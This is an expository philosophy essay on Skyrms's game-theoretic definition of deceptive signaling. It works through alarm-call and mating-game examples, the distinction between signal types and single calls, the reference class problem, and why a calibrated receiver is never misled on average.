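# Deceptive signals and deceptive acts: types, tokens and failed deception in signaling models

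## Signaling games and Skyrms's definition of deception

Deceptive signaling is communication in which a sender misleads a receiver and gains by it. Both people and other animals do it. A poker player may bet heavily on a weak hand, and some monkeys give an alarm call with no predator in sight and take the food their fleeing rivals leave behind. Philosophers traditionally defined deception by the deceiver's mental state, as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief. Newer work defines it by probabilities and payoffs in a simple game-theoretic model of communication, called a sender-receiver game or signaling game. The most influential definition of this kind is in the philosopher Brian Skyrms's 2010 book *Signals*.

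The probabilities in such a definition describe how often a sender gives a certain signal in certain circumstances, but accusations of deception usually concern a single act. It is not obvious whether a definition based on patterns of signaling can settle whether a single act was deceptive, and the answer depends on the details of the model.

### The sender-receiver game

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the signaling game in 1969 to explain how signals could acquire meaning by convention. In a draft of *Signals*, Skyrms (2008) describes the game as follows. Nature picks a state of the world at random. The sender observes the state and sends a signal. The receiver, who sees only the signal, chooses an act. The state and the act together determine each player's payoff. Lewis studied the case in which both players get the same payoff and each state has exactly one right act. Skyrms also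 studied games in which the players' interests conflict, and deception can arise in these games.

The sender's strategy gives the probability of each signal in each state, and the receiver's strategy gives the probability of each act given each signal. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, writes both as matrices of conditional probabilities. The two strategies together form a strategy profile. A player's best response is the strategy with the highest expected payoff against the other player's strategy, and a profile is an equilibrium when each strategy is a best response to the other.

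Signals in the game have no meaning in advance. If the sender and receiver both swap the roles of two signals, all payoffs stay the same, and for Skyrms this symmetry makes the signals' meaning purely conventional. The players also don't need to reason. Godfrey-Smith (2012) recounts in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* that Lewis presupposed rational agents with thoughts of their own, and that Skyrms showed natural selection can produce the same kind of signaling in much simpler creatures.

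Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, give an everyday example. A husband and wife plan to meet, and she tells him over the phone whether it is raining there. If she says "rain", he brings an umbrella; otherwise he leaves it at home. Suppose they speak on Monday and again on Thursday, and she says "rain" both times. She has used one signal type, the word, and produced two tokens, the individual utterances. Her strategy concerns the type, giving the chances that she says "rain" on a wet day and on a dry one. Monday's utterance happened at a particular time and place, when it was either raining or not, and has no frequency of its own. A signal-state pair is a signal type together with the state in which the sender sends it, such as "rain" said on a dry day.

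The sender's strategy determines how much a signal indicates about the state. Bayes's rule gives the amount. It combines the prior probability of a state, its probability before any signal, with the chance of the signal in that state:

P(state | signal) = P(signal | state) × P(state) / P(signal)

P(signal) is the probability of the signal, summed over all the states. The result is the posterior. If half of all days are wet, and the wife says "rain" on every wet day and on one dry day in four, the posterior of rain after "rain" is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.125), or 0.8. A receiver whose beliefs after each signal equal the posterior is calibrated. "Belief" is only figurative for a firefly or a bacterium. To be calibrated, the receiver has to act as if it knew the sender's strategy. Don Fallis and Peter Lewis note in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* that evolution or learning could bring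 it to that point.

### An alarm-call game

Biologists have watched animals misuse alarm calls. Skyrms and Barrett describe Wheeler's 2009 field experiments on tufted capuchin monkeys. The experimenters put pieces of banana on feeding platforms as a group approached and recorded the urgent calls the monkeys use for predators on the ground. Nearly every deceptive call came from a subordinate monkey trying to take food from a dominant one. These calls made nearby dominants flee about 40 percent of the time, and when a call worked, the caller fed better about 70 percent of the time.

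A small invented game has the same structure. A predator is present with probability 1/5. The sender has two signals, a call and silence, and sending either one does not lower its payoff. The sender always calls when a predator is present and calls with probability q when none is. The receiver flees or stays.

| State | Receiver flees | Receiver stays |
|---|---|---|
| Predator | sender 4, receiver 0 | sender 0, receiver −10 |
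| No predator | sender 3, receiver −5 | sender 0, receiver 0 |

The players' interests align when a predator is present, since both do best if the receiver gets away. Their interests conflict when there is no predator, because if the receiver flees, the sender gains 3 (from abandoned food, for example) and the receiver loses 5.

Bayes's rule gives the posterior of a predator after a call:

P(predator | call) = (1/5) / (1/5 + q × 4/5) = 1 / (1 + 4q)

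After silence the posterior is 0, because the sender never keeps quiet about a predator.

The receiver does better to flee when the probability of a predator, p, exceeds 1/3, because fleeing has an expected payoff of −5(1 − p) and staying has one of −10p. The prior is 1/5, so a receiver with no information stays. After a call, the posterior exceeds 1/3 as long as q is below 1/2. Just under that limit, the receiver hears nearly two false calls for every true one and still does better to flee. Skyrms makes the general point in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games* that large payoffs can offset small probabilities, with predators as his example. Such a high rate of false alarms is not far-fetched, since Skyrms and Barrett mention species in which most alarm calls are false.

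### Skyrms's three conditions

For Skyrms a signal carries misinformation when it moves probabilities "in the wrong direction". Misinformation is deception when it is "sent systematically and benefits the sender at the expense of the receiver", in the wording that both Fallis and Lewis and Godfrey-Smith quote. Applied to a signal m that the sender sends in state s, the definition has three conditions:

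1. The signal lowers the probability of s, or raises the probability of some state other than s.
2. The sender systematically sends it and benefits from the receiver's response.
3. The receiver loses by that response.

Godfrey-Smith explains that when Skyrms says a signal moves probabilities, he means only that the probability of a state given the signal differs from its probability without the signal, with the sender's dispositions held fixed. This does not require anyone to change their mind. Skyrms measures the movement for each state as the base-2 logarithm of P(s | m) / P(s), which is positive if the signal raises the probability of the state, negative if it lowers it, and zero if signal and state are independent.

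In the plain sense, a signal is misleading when it lowers the probability the receiver assigns to the true state. Skyrms's test is broader and counts a signal as misleading if it raises the probability of any false state. With two states the tests are equivalent, because lowering the probability of the true state raises that of the false one. With three or more, a signal can raise the probability of both the true state and a false one, and Fallis and Lewis object that Skyrms's test then counts signals as misleading even when they leave the receiver better informed.

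Skyrms's sentence contains no baseline for benefit and expense. Fallis and Lewis supply one from his practice: he compares each player's payoff with what that player would have got had the receiver known the true state for certain. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, turn this into a pair of inequalities. Let R(m) be the receiver's response to the signal and B(s) the receiver's best act in state s. Then, with u for payoff,

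sender benefit: u_sender(s, R(m)) > u_sender(s, B(s))

receiver expense: u_receiver(s, R(m)) < u_receiver(s, B(s))

Since B(s) is the receiver's best act in state s, the receiver can never do better than its baseline, and the expense condition is met exactly when the receiver does something worse than B(s). If the players have identical payoffs, the two inequalities contradict each other, so no signal in Lewis's original games of common interest is deceptive, even if it badly misleads the receiver.

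Some biologists include the expense condition in their definitions of deception and others leave it out, and Skyrms himself doubted that the choice matters much. Fallis and Lewis would drop it for two reasons. People tell white lies for the hearer's own good, and a loss to the receiver does not explain why a sender sends a misleading signal. The second reason is stronger, because they think the benefit condition is there to explain why the sender sends it.

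### Benefit in place of intention

Skyrms loosens two requirements of the traditional analysis of deception, false belief and intention. He replaces false belief with a shift in probabilities, because a big bet in poker may create enough doubt to make an opponent fold without convincing him that the bettor holds a strong hand. He drops intention to cover cases like that of female *Photuris* fireflies, which imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that come. Biologists call this deception, though a firefly surely has no intentions about what another firefly believes.

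If a definition of deception simply dropped intention, it would include senders that mislead their receivers because they misperceive the state or make a random slip, and few people would call either case deception. Requiring intention excludes these accidents. Fallis and Lewis argue that requiring a benefit to the sender can exclude them too, without assuming that the sender has a mind. If a misleading signal benefits its sender, selection or some other mechanism reinforces sending it, which explains why it recurs. The sender does not have to feel or want the benefit. For evolved signals it can be reproductive success, and Fallis and Lewis, like Skyrms, also count benefits that reach the sender's genes through its relatives. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, an online essay on the same model, also replaces intention with benefit, which it takes directly from the rewards in the game.

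Skyrms and Barrett built a model that shows such reinforcement step by step. At first the sender and the receiver have a common interest, since both succeed if the receiver flees when there is a predator and stays when there is none. The sender has an urn for each state, with balls that stand for signals, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, with balls that stand for acts. Each draws a ball at random and does what is on it. After a success, each puts the ball back and adds another of the same kind, which makes that choice more likely. They learn to signal reliably this way. Then the sender acquires a second component, which can substitute the predator signal for the honest one. This component has its own urn for occasions when there is no predator and the sender can safely gain by deceiving. If the receiver flees on such an occasion, the component gets two extra balls instead of one.

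In simulations of a million further plays, the sender's success rate at lying on the safe occasions was 0.896. Urns have no intentions, and the payoff alone was enough to establish and sustain the false calls. But this worked only while the chances to deceive were limited. They made up a quarter of all plays, and Skyrms and Barrett report that much more frequent lying eventually undermines the meanings the players had learned. The modelers also gave the sender the option of lying and a separate urn for the occasions that suit it, so the simulation is better evidence about what sustains deceptive calls than about how animals first come to make them. Whether benefit by Skyrms's baseline always excludes accidents is a separate question, and Fallis and Lewis think it does not.

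### False calls at q = 1/8

Suppose the sender in the alarm-call game gives a false call on one predator-free occasion in eight. A predator is present on 8 out of 40 occasions, and the sender calls on all 8. On the other 32, it calls 4 times. The receiver therefore hears 12 calls, of which 8 are true, so the posterior probability of a predator after a call is 2/3. This is well above 1/3, so the receiver flees whenever it hears a call.

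In the first case, the sender calls with no predator near. The call lowers the probability of the true state, no predator, from 4/5 to 1/3 and raises that of the false state from 1/5 to 2/3. On Skyrms's logarithmic measure, these changes are −1.26 and +1.74 bits. The signal is misleading both in the ordinary sense and by Skyrms's test. If the receiver had known the state, it would have stayed, and both players would have got 0. Instead it flees, so the sender gains 3 and the receiver loses 5. The false calls are a standing part of the sender's strategy, so they are also systematic, and the call is therefore deceptive.

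A call made when a predator is near produces the same posterior, but it moves the probability of a predator toward the truth, from 1/5 to 2/3. The receiver flees, as it would with full knowledge, and the payoffs of 4 and 0 match the baseline. None of the three conditions holds in full, so the call is not deceptive. Silence is not deceptive either, because the sender is silent only when there is no predator, and silence raises the probability of that state from 4/5 to 1.

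The benefit of the true call also depends on the baseline. Compared with no signal, when the receiver would have stayed, the call gains the sender 4 and saves the receiver 10. Compared with what would happen if the receiver were fully informed, it gains neither of them anything. For the false call, the two baselines happen to give the same result, because the receiver would have stayed whether uninformed or fully informed.

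None of this requires a gullible receiver. The receiver may know the sender's strategy and still do best to flee at every call, because its average payoff is then −1/2 per occasion, against −2 if it ignored the calls. Similarly, a poker player can fall for a bluff from an opponent she knows to be a bluffer. Fallis and Lewis let their receivers respond optimally so that deception in their examples never depends on ignorance or irrationality.

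This profile is not an equilibrium. As long as the receiver flees at calls, a sender with no predator near gets 3 for calling and 0 for silence, so its best response is to call every time. But once q passes 1/2, the receiver does better to stay. Because the sender wants the receiver to flee in both states, the game has no equilibrium in which the receiver flees. David Lewis confined his analysis to equilibria. Skyrms's definition has no such restriction, which would exclude every false call that makes the receiver flee. Fallis and Lewis follow Skyrms in this, quoting his remark that "a lot of life is lived out of equilibrium" and that deception is one of the forces that drive a system toward equilibrium. In the alarm-call game, the gain of 3 is such a force because it favors more and more false calls.

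## What the definitions classify: signals in states, not single acts

At q = 1/8, the sender in the alarm-call game makes four false calls in 40 occasions, and a single calculation classed all four as deceptive. The calculation used the prior, the sender's strategy, the receiver's response and the payoffs, but no facts about any particular call. Someone who watches a monkey give a false alarm and says "that was deceptive" could therefore be judging at least four different things. The narrowest is the token, which is that one call. The signal-state pair includes every call the monkey gives when no predator is near. The signal type includes all its calls, true and false, and the strategy includes both its calls and its silences.

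The classification can differ from level to level. The call is deceptive when no predator is near and not deceptive when one is, so each pair of signal and state has a clear classification. The call as a type does not, because 8 of the 12 calls are true. Averaged over the 12 calls, the sender gains 1 and the receiver loses 5/3 compared with a fully informed receiver's response, but no actual call has those payoffs. The strategy also includes 28 silences, none of which misleads anyone.

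### Shifts of level in the literature

Skyrms's definition moves within two sentences from a condition that can apply to a single act of signaling (a token) to one that cannot. His test for misinformation concerns "the state in which it is sent", which fits either a token or a pair of a signal and a state. His next condition is that the sender sends the misinformation systematically. A monkey may give false calls systematically, but the condition cannot apply to the call it gave on Monday, because that call happened only once.

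The philosopher Gregory McWhirter restated the definition more formally, and Artiga and Paternotte reproduce his version. It classes "the use of signal M" as deceptive if that use carries misinformation and if "signals of type M" systematically benefit the sender and harm the receiver. "Use" could refer to a single act, while "type" covers every sending of the signal. The inequalities that specify benefit and harm contain a particular state, so they apply to pairs of a signal and a state. The condition holds for every false call when it is applied to these pairs. If it covered all signals of the type, the true alarm calls would count too, and two-thirds of the calls bring the sender no benefit by Skyrms's baseline.

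Fallis and Lewis are more explicit. They ask whether sending a particular signal in a particular state counts as deception, and they classify only such signal-state pairs. But when they look for the benefit that explains a misleading signal, they check first the payoff of that signal in that state and then the expected payoff of the full strategy.

Godfrey-Smith distinguishes "uses" of a signal that help to keep signaling going from those that would undermine it if they became more common. These must be kinds of use, since a single act can't become more common. He also asks whether a signal's content can be accurate or inaccurate on a particular occasion, which seems to be a question about tokens. One of his answers is to measure how far the posterior is from the truth, as −log₂ P(actual state | signal). At q = 1/8, this is −log₂(1/3), or about 1.58 bits, for a false call and about 0.58 bits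 for a true one. The measure separates false calls from true ones, but it gives all four false calls the same score.

### Why tokens of one pair share a verdict

Godfrey-Smith's measure gives them the same score for a reason that applies to Skyrms's whole definition. The argument has five premises:

1. The posterior depends only on the prior and the sender's strategy. Bayes's rule uses nothing else.
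2. Whether signal m misleads in state s depends only on how the posterior differs from the prior. This holds both for the plain sense of "misleading" and for Skyrms's broader test.
3. The receiver's response depends only on the signal type, because the receiver sees nothing else.
4. Each player's payoff depends only on the state and the receiver's act. Artiga and Paternotte note that if signals are costly, the payoff depends on the signal as well, but this is still the signal type.
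5. Whether the sender sends m systematically in s depends only on its strategy.

Two false calls under one strategy profile have the same state, signal, prior, strategies and payoffs. They therefore produce the same shift in probability, the same response, the same benefit to the sender and the same loss to the receiver. The definitions must then classify both calls as deceptive or neither.

The premises only restate how the model works, so anyone who wants different verdicts on the two calls has to change the model or show that the calls belong to different states. The third premise allows one possible difference between the calls, because a receiver may respond at random. Suppose it flees in response to 40 percent of calls, the rate among dominant capuchins in Wheeler's experiments. Every false call then has the same expected benefit of 0.4 × 3, or 1.2. If one counts the actual payoff instead,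 the sender gains 3 when the receiver flees and nothing when it doesn't, so the verdict depends on chance even though the sender does the same thing each time. Fallis and Lewis let the response itself be a mixture of acts, so the verdict still applies to the pair of signal and state.

Two such calls can differ in ways that matter to an accusation. Suppose that on two of the 32 predator-free occasions the sender mistakes a branch for a snake, and on two others it sees that the ground is clear and calls to get the food. The rate of false calls is still 4 in 32. Godfrey-Smith explains that in Skyrms's framework the sender's dispositions include any imperfections in its perception and in its production of signals, so q includes both the mistakes and the deliberate false calls. All four calls mislead the receiver equally, and each gains the sender 3. Yet Artiga and Paternotte hold that any acceptable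 definition must distinguish deception from error. The benefit condition may distinguish a deceptive pattern from a mistaken one, but here it cannot distinguish a deceptive call from a mistaken one within the same pattern.

Receivers also differ from one occasion to the next. One monkey may have just searched the ground when it hears the call, another may have only the call to go on, and a third may not be listening. The posterior of 2/3 is based only on the call. Fallis and Lewis point out that two pieces of evidence can each be misleading on their own, although the second does not mislead someone who already has the first. Whether Monday's call misled its hearer therefore depends on what that hearer already knew. Wind may also garble a call so that the hearer mistakes it for another sound. A modeler can include this noise as a rate of garbling, but the model still leaves out the fact that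 the wind blew on Monday.

### No information outside a strategy

A signal in the game carries only the information that the sender's whole pattern of use gives it, so Monday's call cannot be judged alone, even though it was a predator call and there was no predator. Fallis and Lewis give the example of a signal that the sender uses in every state. Sending it in any one of those states misleads no one, because it is uninformative. A new signal would not change the probabilities either, since no strategy yet connects it with any state.

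How misleading the monkey's false alarm call is on Monday depends on how often it calls falsely on other days. At q = 1/8, a false call lowers the probability of the true state from 4/5 to 1/3. At q = 1/4, the probability falls only to 1/2, and at q = 1 it stays at 4/5. The more often the monkey calls falsely, the less each false call misleads a calibrated receiver. The sound, the empty forest and the caller's behavior on Monday could be identical in all three cases. If q is a long-run frequency, the other days include future ones.

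### One sender who varies, or many who do not

The strategy that supplies the probabilities does not have to belong to one individual. Fallis and Lewis describe an imaginary species with three equally common types of female: Terrestrial, Amphibious and Purely Aquatic. Each female sends a signal about her type, and the male then chooses where to mate. A Terrestrial female sends the signal they translate as "I am Terrestrial" with probability 7/9 and "I am Amphibious" with probability 2/9. These probabilities are reversed for an Amphibious female, and Purely Aquatic females have their own signal.

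When an Amphibious female sends "I am Terrestrial", the probability that she is Amphibious falls from 1/3 to 2/9. The male takes her to the beach, which is worth 10 to her, whereas a fully informed male's choice would be worth 2. Fallis and Lewis class this pairing of state and signal as deceptive. When she sends "I am Amphibious", the male also takes her to the beach, but the probability that she is Amphibious rises to 7/9 and he is not misled.

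They offer two stories that fit these numbers. Either every Amphibious female claims to be Terrestrial 22.2 percent of the time, or 22.2 percent of Amphibious females always claim it and the rest never do. A mixed strategy can describe both situations, and a male who cannot tell the females apart has the same posterior in each.

The two stories can lead to different verdicts on an individual. Suppose that in the alarm-call game one sender in eight calls on every occasion and the other seven call only for predators. Out of 40 occasions, the constant callers have 5 and call on all of them, once truly. The honest senders have the other 35 and call 7 times, always truly. A receiver that cannot tell the senders apart hears 12 calls, 8 of them true, and flees just as before. A constant caller's false calls are deceptive when judged by the population's strategy. But her own calls accompany a predator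 only one time in five, which is the prior, so they carry no information when judged by her own strategy. A receiver who knew her habits would ignore her calls, and she would gain nothing from them.

Judging whether an individual deceives thus requires choosing between the individual's own strategy and the population's, and Skyrms's three conditions do not specify which to use. McWhirter (2016), in *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, explicitly includes the population of senders in his definition. The mating game requires using the population's strategy, because a female presumably stays the same type for life. Her own record therefore contains only one state, and her signals can be compared with those of other types only by looking at the population.

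### Describing the states more finely

One way to separate thefts from mistakes is to split the state "no predator", which includes both. Suppose that food is within the sender's reach on 8 of the 32 predator-free occasions and not on the other 24. The sender makes 3 false calls when there is food and 1 when there is none, and it now gains 3 from the receiver's flight only if there is food to take. The receiver's payoffs are as before, and it still flees at every call, because 8 of the 12 calls are true. The false call without food now fails the benefit condition, since the sender gets 0 whether the receiver flees or stays, while each false call near food still gains the sender 3. Splitting the state therefore distinguishes the useless false alarm from the profitable ones without appealing to intention.

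But the split also changes which signals are misleading, even though the monkeys behave as before and the receiver still flees when there is no predator. A call raises the probability of "no predator, food within reach" from 1/5 (8/40) to 1/4 (3/12). The profitable false call therefore raises the probability of the true state, so it is no longer misleading in the plain sense. It is still misleading by Skyrms's broader test, because it also raises the probability of a predator from 1/5 to 2/3.

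One could avoid this by using the finer states only to measure the sender's benefit, and measuring misleadingness with the two states that matter to the receiver, predator and no predator. That seems right here, since the receiver does not care whether there is food. But this adds a rule, and applying it requires deciding which differences matter to the receiver.

The finer description still doesn't separate all lies from all mistakes. A monkey with food in reach can take a branch for a snake too. To separate that call from a theft, one would have to add the branch to the state, and then perhaps the light, the monkey's hunger and whatever it was looking at. Taken to the limit, this makes each of the 40 occasions a state of its own. The sender either called on a given occasion or did not, so the frequency of the call in that state is 1 or 0. For any occasion s with a call,

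P(s | call) = 1 × (1/40) / (12/40) = 1/12

Each occasion had a prior probability of 1/40, and every call, true or false, raises the probability of the occasion on which it occurs. In general, the posterior is P(s)/P(m), which is never below P(s), so no signal ever misleads in the plain sense. Nearly all signals do mislead by Skyrms's test, because each call also raises the probability of the 11 other occasions with calls. At this point, neither test separates false calls from true ones.

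### The reference class problem

Philosophers of probability call this difficulty the reference class problem. A frequency describes a class of cases, and a single case belongs to many classes with different frequencies. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, give the example of an insurer estimating the chance that a woman named Alice will die within a year. The insurer has to group her with similar people and count the deaths among them. Nobody else is identical to Alice in every way, so the insurer has to choose which differences to ignore, and different choices give different death rates.

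The problem is worst when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Roth and Tolbert repeat a case about Alfred, who attended a rodeo where 99 percent of the crowd had not paid. Only 10 percent of the former boy scouts and a third of the Canadians there had not paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former boy scout in the crowd, so the class that fits him best contains no one else to estimate a rate from.

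A false alarm call can be in the same position as Alfred. Suppose a monkey meets predators on one in five occasions, both near food and at dusk, and always calls when it does. When there is no predator, it calls on three in four occasions near food and on one in ten at dusk. Using the rate near food, the probability of a predator given a call is 1/4, and the receiver's best response is to stay. Using the rate at dusk, the probability is 5/7, and the best response is to flee. If the monkey has called only once near food at dusk, that call counts as harmless when classed with calls near food and as deceptive when classed with calls at dusk.

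One reply is to use the most specific class for which there are reliable data, a rule that Roth and Tolbert trace to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. Under this rule, we would stop splitting states well before each class had only one member. But it doesn't settle which class to use when two equally specific classes conflict, and it makes whether a call counts as deceptive depend on how many other calls someone has recorded. The philosopher Wesley Salmon required a class that cannot be divided further into groups with different probabilities. Roth and Tolbert point out that no finite amount of data can verify that a class meets this requirement.

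Roth and Tolbert's own proposal concerns large numbers of predictions. If two statistical models disagree about many cases, those cases can be treated as a class, and their outcomes will show that at least one model is wrong. An observer with thousands of recorded calls could use this method to correct a description of the monkeys' strategy. Roth and Tolbert do not claim that it settles the probability for one individual.

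Another reply is to give up frequencies and use the receiver's credence, its degree of belief on the occasion, which might differ between two tokens. But Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the problem also arises for other interpretations of probability. The reply is also hard to apply to fireflies, and even where it applies, something has to determine what the credence should be. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) makes this objection to a similar move elsewhere, arguing that calling the probabilities credences leaves open which objective considerations ought to constrain them. For a monkey hearing a call, the obvious constraint is the record of earlier calls, and using that record again requires choosing a reference class.

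Propensities are more promising. A propensity is a tendency of a particular set-up to produce an outcome, so it can exist on one occasion even if the occasion never recurs. On Monday morning the monkey might have had a propensity of 1/8 to call if no predator was near and of 1 to call if one was. Together these amount to a strategy for that morning. But they do not by themselves yield the probability of the state given the signal, which the definition of misleading needs, because the monkey's call has no propensity to produce the predator it responds to. This is known as Humphreys' problem, after the philosopher Paul Humphreys. *The propensity theory* (2007) claims to solve both this and the reference class problem with a causal account of probability.

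In the alarm-call game, one could also combine the propensities with a prior and apply Bayes's rule. The prior would then need a reference class or a propensity of its own. Even then, the definitions would classify Monday's call by what the monkey was disposed to do that morning, including what it would have done if there had been a snake. If the monkey had the same dispositions and the same chance of meeting a predator on Thursday, the definitions would classify a false call that day the same way, even if the monkey called to steal on Monday and by mistake on Thursday.

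## Signals that mislead in some states and inform in others

A signal type can mislead in one state and inform in another, as the alarm call does. Deciding whether it is deceptive in each state does not settle whether the type is deceptive as a whole. Skyrms thought that some games have an equilibrium in which every signal deceives, and whether he was right depends on how we combine the verdicts for individual states.

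### Skyrms's three-state game

The mating story about Terrestrial, Amphibious and Purely Aquatic females illustrates what Fallis and Lewis call Game 1, a game from Skyrms's book. In each cell, the first number is the female's payoff and the second is the male's.

| State | Dry land (A1) | Water (A2) | Beach (A3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial (S1) | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious (S2) | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
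| Purely Aquatic (S3) | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

If the female is Purely Aquatic, both she and the male prefer the water. Terrestrial and Amphibious females prefer the beach, but the male prefers dry land with a Terrestrial female and the water with an Amphibious one. When he can't tell which of these two types she is, the beach is his safe choice, because it gives him a payoff of 8 with either, while land and water each give him 10 with one type and 0 with the other. With no signal, he chooses the water, for an expected payoff of 6.7. A Terrestrial or Amphibious female therefore does best if the male learns that she is not Purely Aquatic and little else.

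In the strategy profile System 1.1, Terrestrial and Amphibious females both send M1, and Purely Aquatic females send M2. The male starts by assigning each type a probability of 1/3. After M1, he assigns 1/2 each to Terrestrial and Amphibious and 0 to Purely Aquatic, and he goes to the beach. After M2, he is certain that she is Purely Aquatic and goes to the water.

System 1.2 is the mixed profile from the earlier example, with "I am Terrestrial" as M1, "I am Amphibious" as M2 and the Purely Aquatic females' own signal as M3. After M1, the probabilities of the three types are (7/9, 2/9, 0). Dry land would give the male an average payoff of 7.8, while the beach gives him 8, so he goes to the beach. He also goes there after M2, by the same calculation. Both profiles are equilibria.

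| Profile | Signal | True state | Its probability | Change in bits | Misleading in the plain sense | Misleading by Skyrms's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | M1 | Terrestrial or Amphibious | 1/3 to 1/2 | +0.585 | no | yes |
| 1.1 | M2 | Purely Aquatic | 1/3 to 1 | +1.585 | no | no |
| 1.2 | M1 | Terrestrial | 1/3 to 7/9 | +1.222 | no | no |
| 1.2 | M1 | Amphibious | 1/3 to 2/9 | −0.585 | yes | yes |
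| 1.2 | M2 | Terrestrial | 1/3 to 2/9 | −0.585 | yes | yes |
| 1.2 | M2 | Amphibious | 1/3 to 7/9 | +1.222 | no | no |
| 1.2 | M3 | Purely Aquatic | 1/3 to 1 | +1.585 | no | no |

In every row with a "yes" in the last column, Skyrms's other conditions hold as well. The female gets 10 at the beach instead of the 2 she would get if the male chose with full information, and he gets 8 instead of 10. M1 in System 1.1 is therefore deceptive by Skyrms's definition every time a female sends it. Fallis and Lewis reject that verdict, though they accept the verdicts on System 1.2.

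In both profiles, the males take Terrestrial and Amphibious females to the beach and Purely Aquatic ones to the water, so the payoffs are the same. The profiles differ only in what the signals lead the males to expect.

### The three cups

The argument against Skyrms's verdict on System 1.1 uses a shell game. A street performer hides a ball under one of three cups, and a passer-by turns over the third cup and finds nothing. Her probabilities move from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). If the ball is under the first cup, her probability for the second cup, a false location, has risen, but her probability for the true location has risen in the same ratio. She has learned only that the ball is not under the third cup, and it would be odd to say that this misled her. A male who receives M1 in System 1.1 undergoes exactly the same shift in probabilities.

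The same thing happens whenever evidence eliminates one of three or more possibilities, because the probabilities of the others, including false ones, have to rise. Under Skyrms's test, learning by elimination therefore counts as a way of being misled.

Skyrms's test also has the strange consequence that a change in probabilities and its reversal can both count as misleading. Suppose the first of three states is the true one, and some evidence moves the probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). By Skyrms's test, this evidence is misleading because it raises the probability of the second state, which is false. Evidence that reverses the change is also misleading, because it raises the probability of the third state, which is also false. If further evidence instead moves the probabilities from (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), it is misleading because the third state again becomes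 more probable, even though the two steps together raise the probability of the true state and lower that of each false one.

The plain sense of "misleading", which depends only on the probability of the true state, avoids all this and corresponds to scoring accuracy by the logarithmic rule. Some formal epistemologists prefer the Brier rule, which adds up the squared errors for all the states, so the score also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the false ones. Fallis and Lewis take no side, but they have to show that their verdict on System 1.2 holds under either rule. When an Amphibious female sends M1, the probability of her true type falls to 2/9, but the male also gains by learning that she isn't Purely Aquatic.

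They compare both the even distribution and (7/9, 2/9, 0) with a third, (2/3, 1/3, 0). The third is no more accurate than the even distribution, since it gives the true state the same 1/3 and puts the rest on one false state. It is clearly more accurate than (7/9, 2/9, 0), which gives the true state less probability and the same false state more. So M1 leaves the male further from the truth than before. On the Brier rule, his error rises from 0.67 to 1.21.

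### Misleading in any state, in most, or on average

M1 in System 1.2 thus misleads when an Amphibious female sends it and informs when a Terrestrial one does. Calling a signal type deceptive if it deceives in any state would be a severe standard. An alarm call that is false once in a thousand times would count as deceptive, and so would both M1 and M2 in System 1.2, although each leads the male to the right type seven times out of nine.

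A more lenient standard would require the signal to mislead in most cases, but "most cases" could mean most states or most of the times the signal is sent. When q is strictly between 0 and 1, the alarm call misleads in exactly one of its two states. The share of calls that mislead rises with q and passes one half at q = 1/4. The receiver still does best to flee at every call until q reaches 1/2, so between 1/4 and 1/2 it benefits from heeding a signal that misleads more often than it informs.

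Counting cases also ignores how far the signal moves the probabilities in each case. The natural way to account for this is to average the change in the log probability of the true state over all the occasions on which the sender sends the signal. For a calibrated receiver, this average is never negative.

### Why the average is never negative

Given a signal m, the state s is the true one with probability P(s | m). The expected change in the log probability of the true state is therefore

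Σ P(s | m) × log₂ [P(s | m) / P(s)]

where the sum covers the states in which the sender sends m. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. As Godfrey-Smith explains, Skyrms himself uses it to measure the quantity of information in a signal.

The proof that it can't be negative needs only one fact about logarithms: ln x is never greater than x − 1. Put P(s) / P(s | m) in place of x, multiply by P(s | m), and add up the states:

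Σ P(s | m) × ln [P(s) / P(s | m)] ≤ Σ [P(s) − P(s | m)] = Σ P(s) − 1 ≤ 0

The last step holds because the priors of the states in which the sender sends m add up to at most 1. Inverting the fraction reverses the sign, so the expected change is at least 0, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. The change is exactly 0 only if the posterior equals the prior, meaning the signal is uninformative.

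For the alarm call at q = 1/8, the log probability of the true state rises by 1.737 bits with each true call and falls by 1.263 bits with each false one. Two calls in three are true, so the average is

2/3 × 1.737 − 1/3 × 1.263 = 0.737 bits

Even at q = 2/5, when most calls are false, the average is +0.13 bits, because a calibrated receiver already discounts every call to allow for false ones. So it gains less from a true call than a trusting receiver would, but also loses less from a false one.

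In the mating game, M1 sometimes misleads in System 1.2 but never in System 1.1. Yet it is more informative on average in System 1.2, at 0.821 bits compared with 0.585 bits.

The same result holds under the Brier rule instead of the logarithmic one. The average improvement is then the sum of the squared differences between posterior and prior, which can't be negative. So if a deceptive signal type is one that misleads on average, no signal type is deceptive for a calibrated receiver, and the definition is useless for classifying signal types. It is more informative to say in which states a signal misleads, how often the sender sends it in those states, and how far it moves the probabilities.

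### Receivers who have not caught up

The result fails if the receiver isn't calibrated. Write c(s | m) for the probability the receiver actually assigns to s after m, and assume that it starts from the correct prior. The average change is now

Σ P(s | m) × log₂ [c(s | m) / P(s)]

This equals the divergence of the posterior from the prior, minus the divergence of the posterior from the receiver's own probabilities. The first divergence is the information the signal carries, and the second is a penalty for misreading it. If the penalty is larger, the signal misleads on average.

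Suppose the sender in the alarm-call game used to call falsely on only one predator-free occasion in 76. The receiver learned to put a probability of 0.95 on a predator after a call, which was correct at the time. Then the sender starts to call falsely on half of these occasions. The true posterior drops to 1/3, but the receiver goes on assigning 0.95. A true call raises its probability for the true state from 0.2 to 0.95, a gain of 2.248 bits. A false call lowers it from 0.8 to 0.05, a loss of 4 bits. Two calls in three are now false, so the average is

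1/3 × 2.248 − 2/3 × 4 = −1.917 bits

A calibrated receiver would gain 0.07 bits from the same calls. The penalty for misreading them is 1.99 bits.

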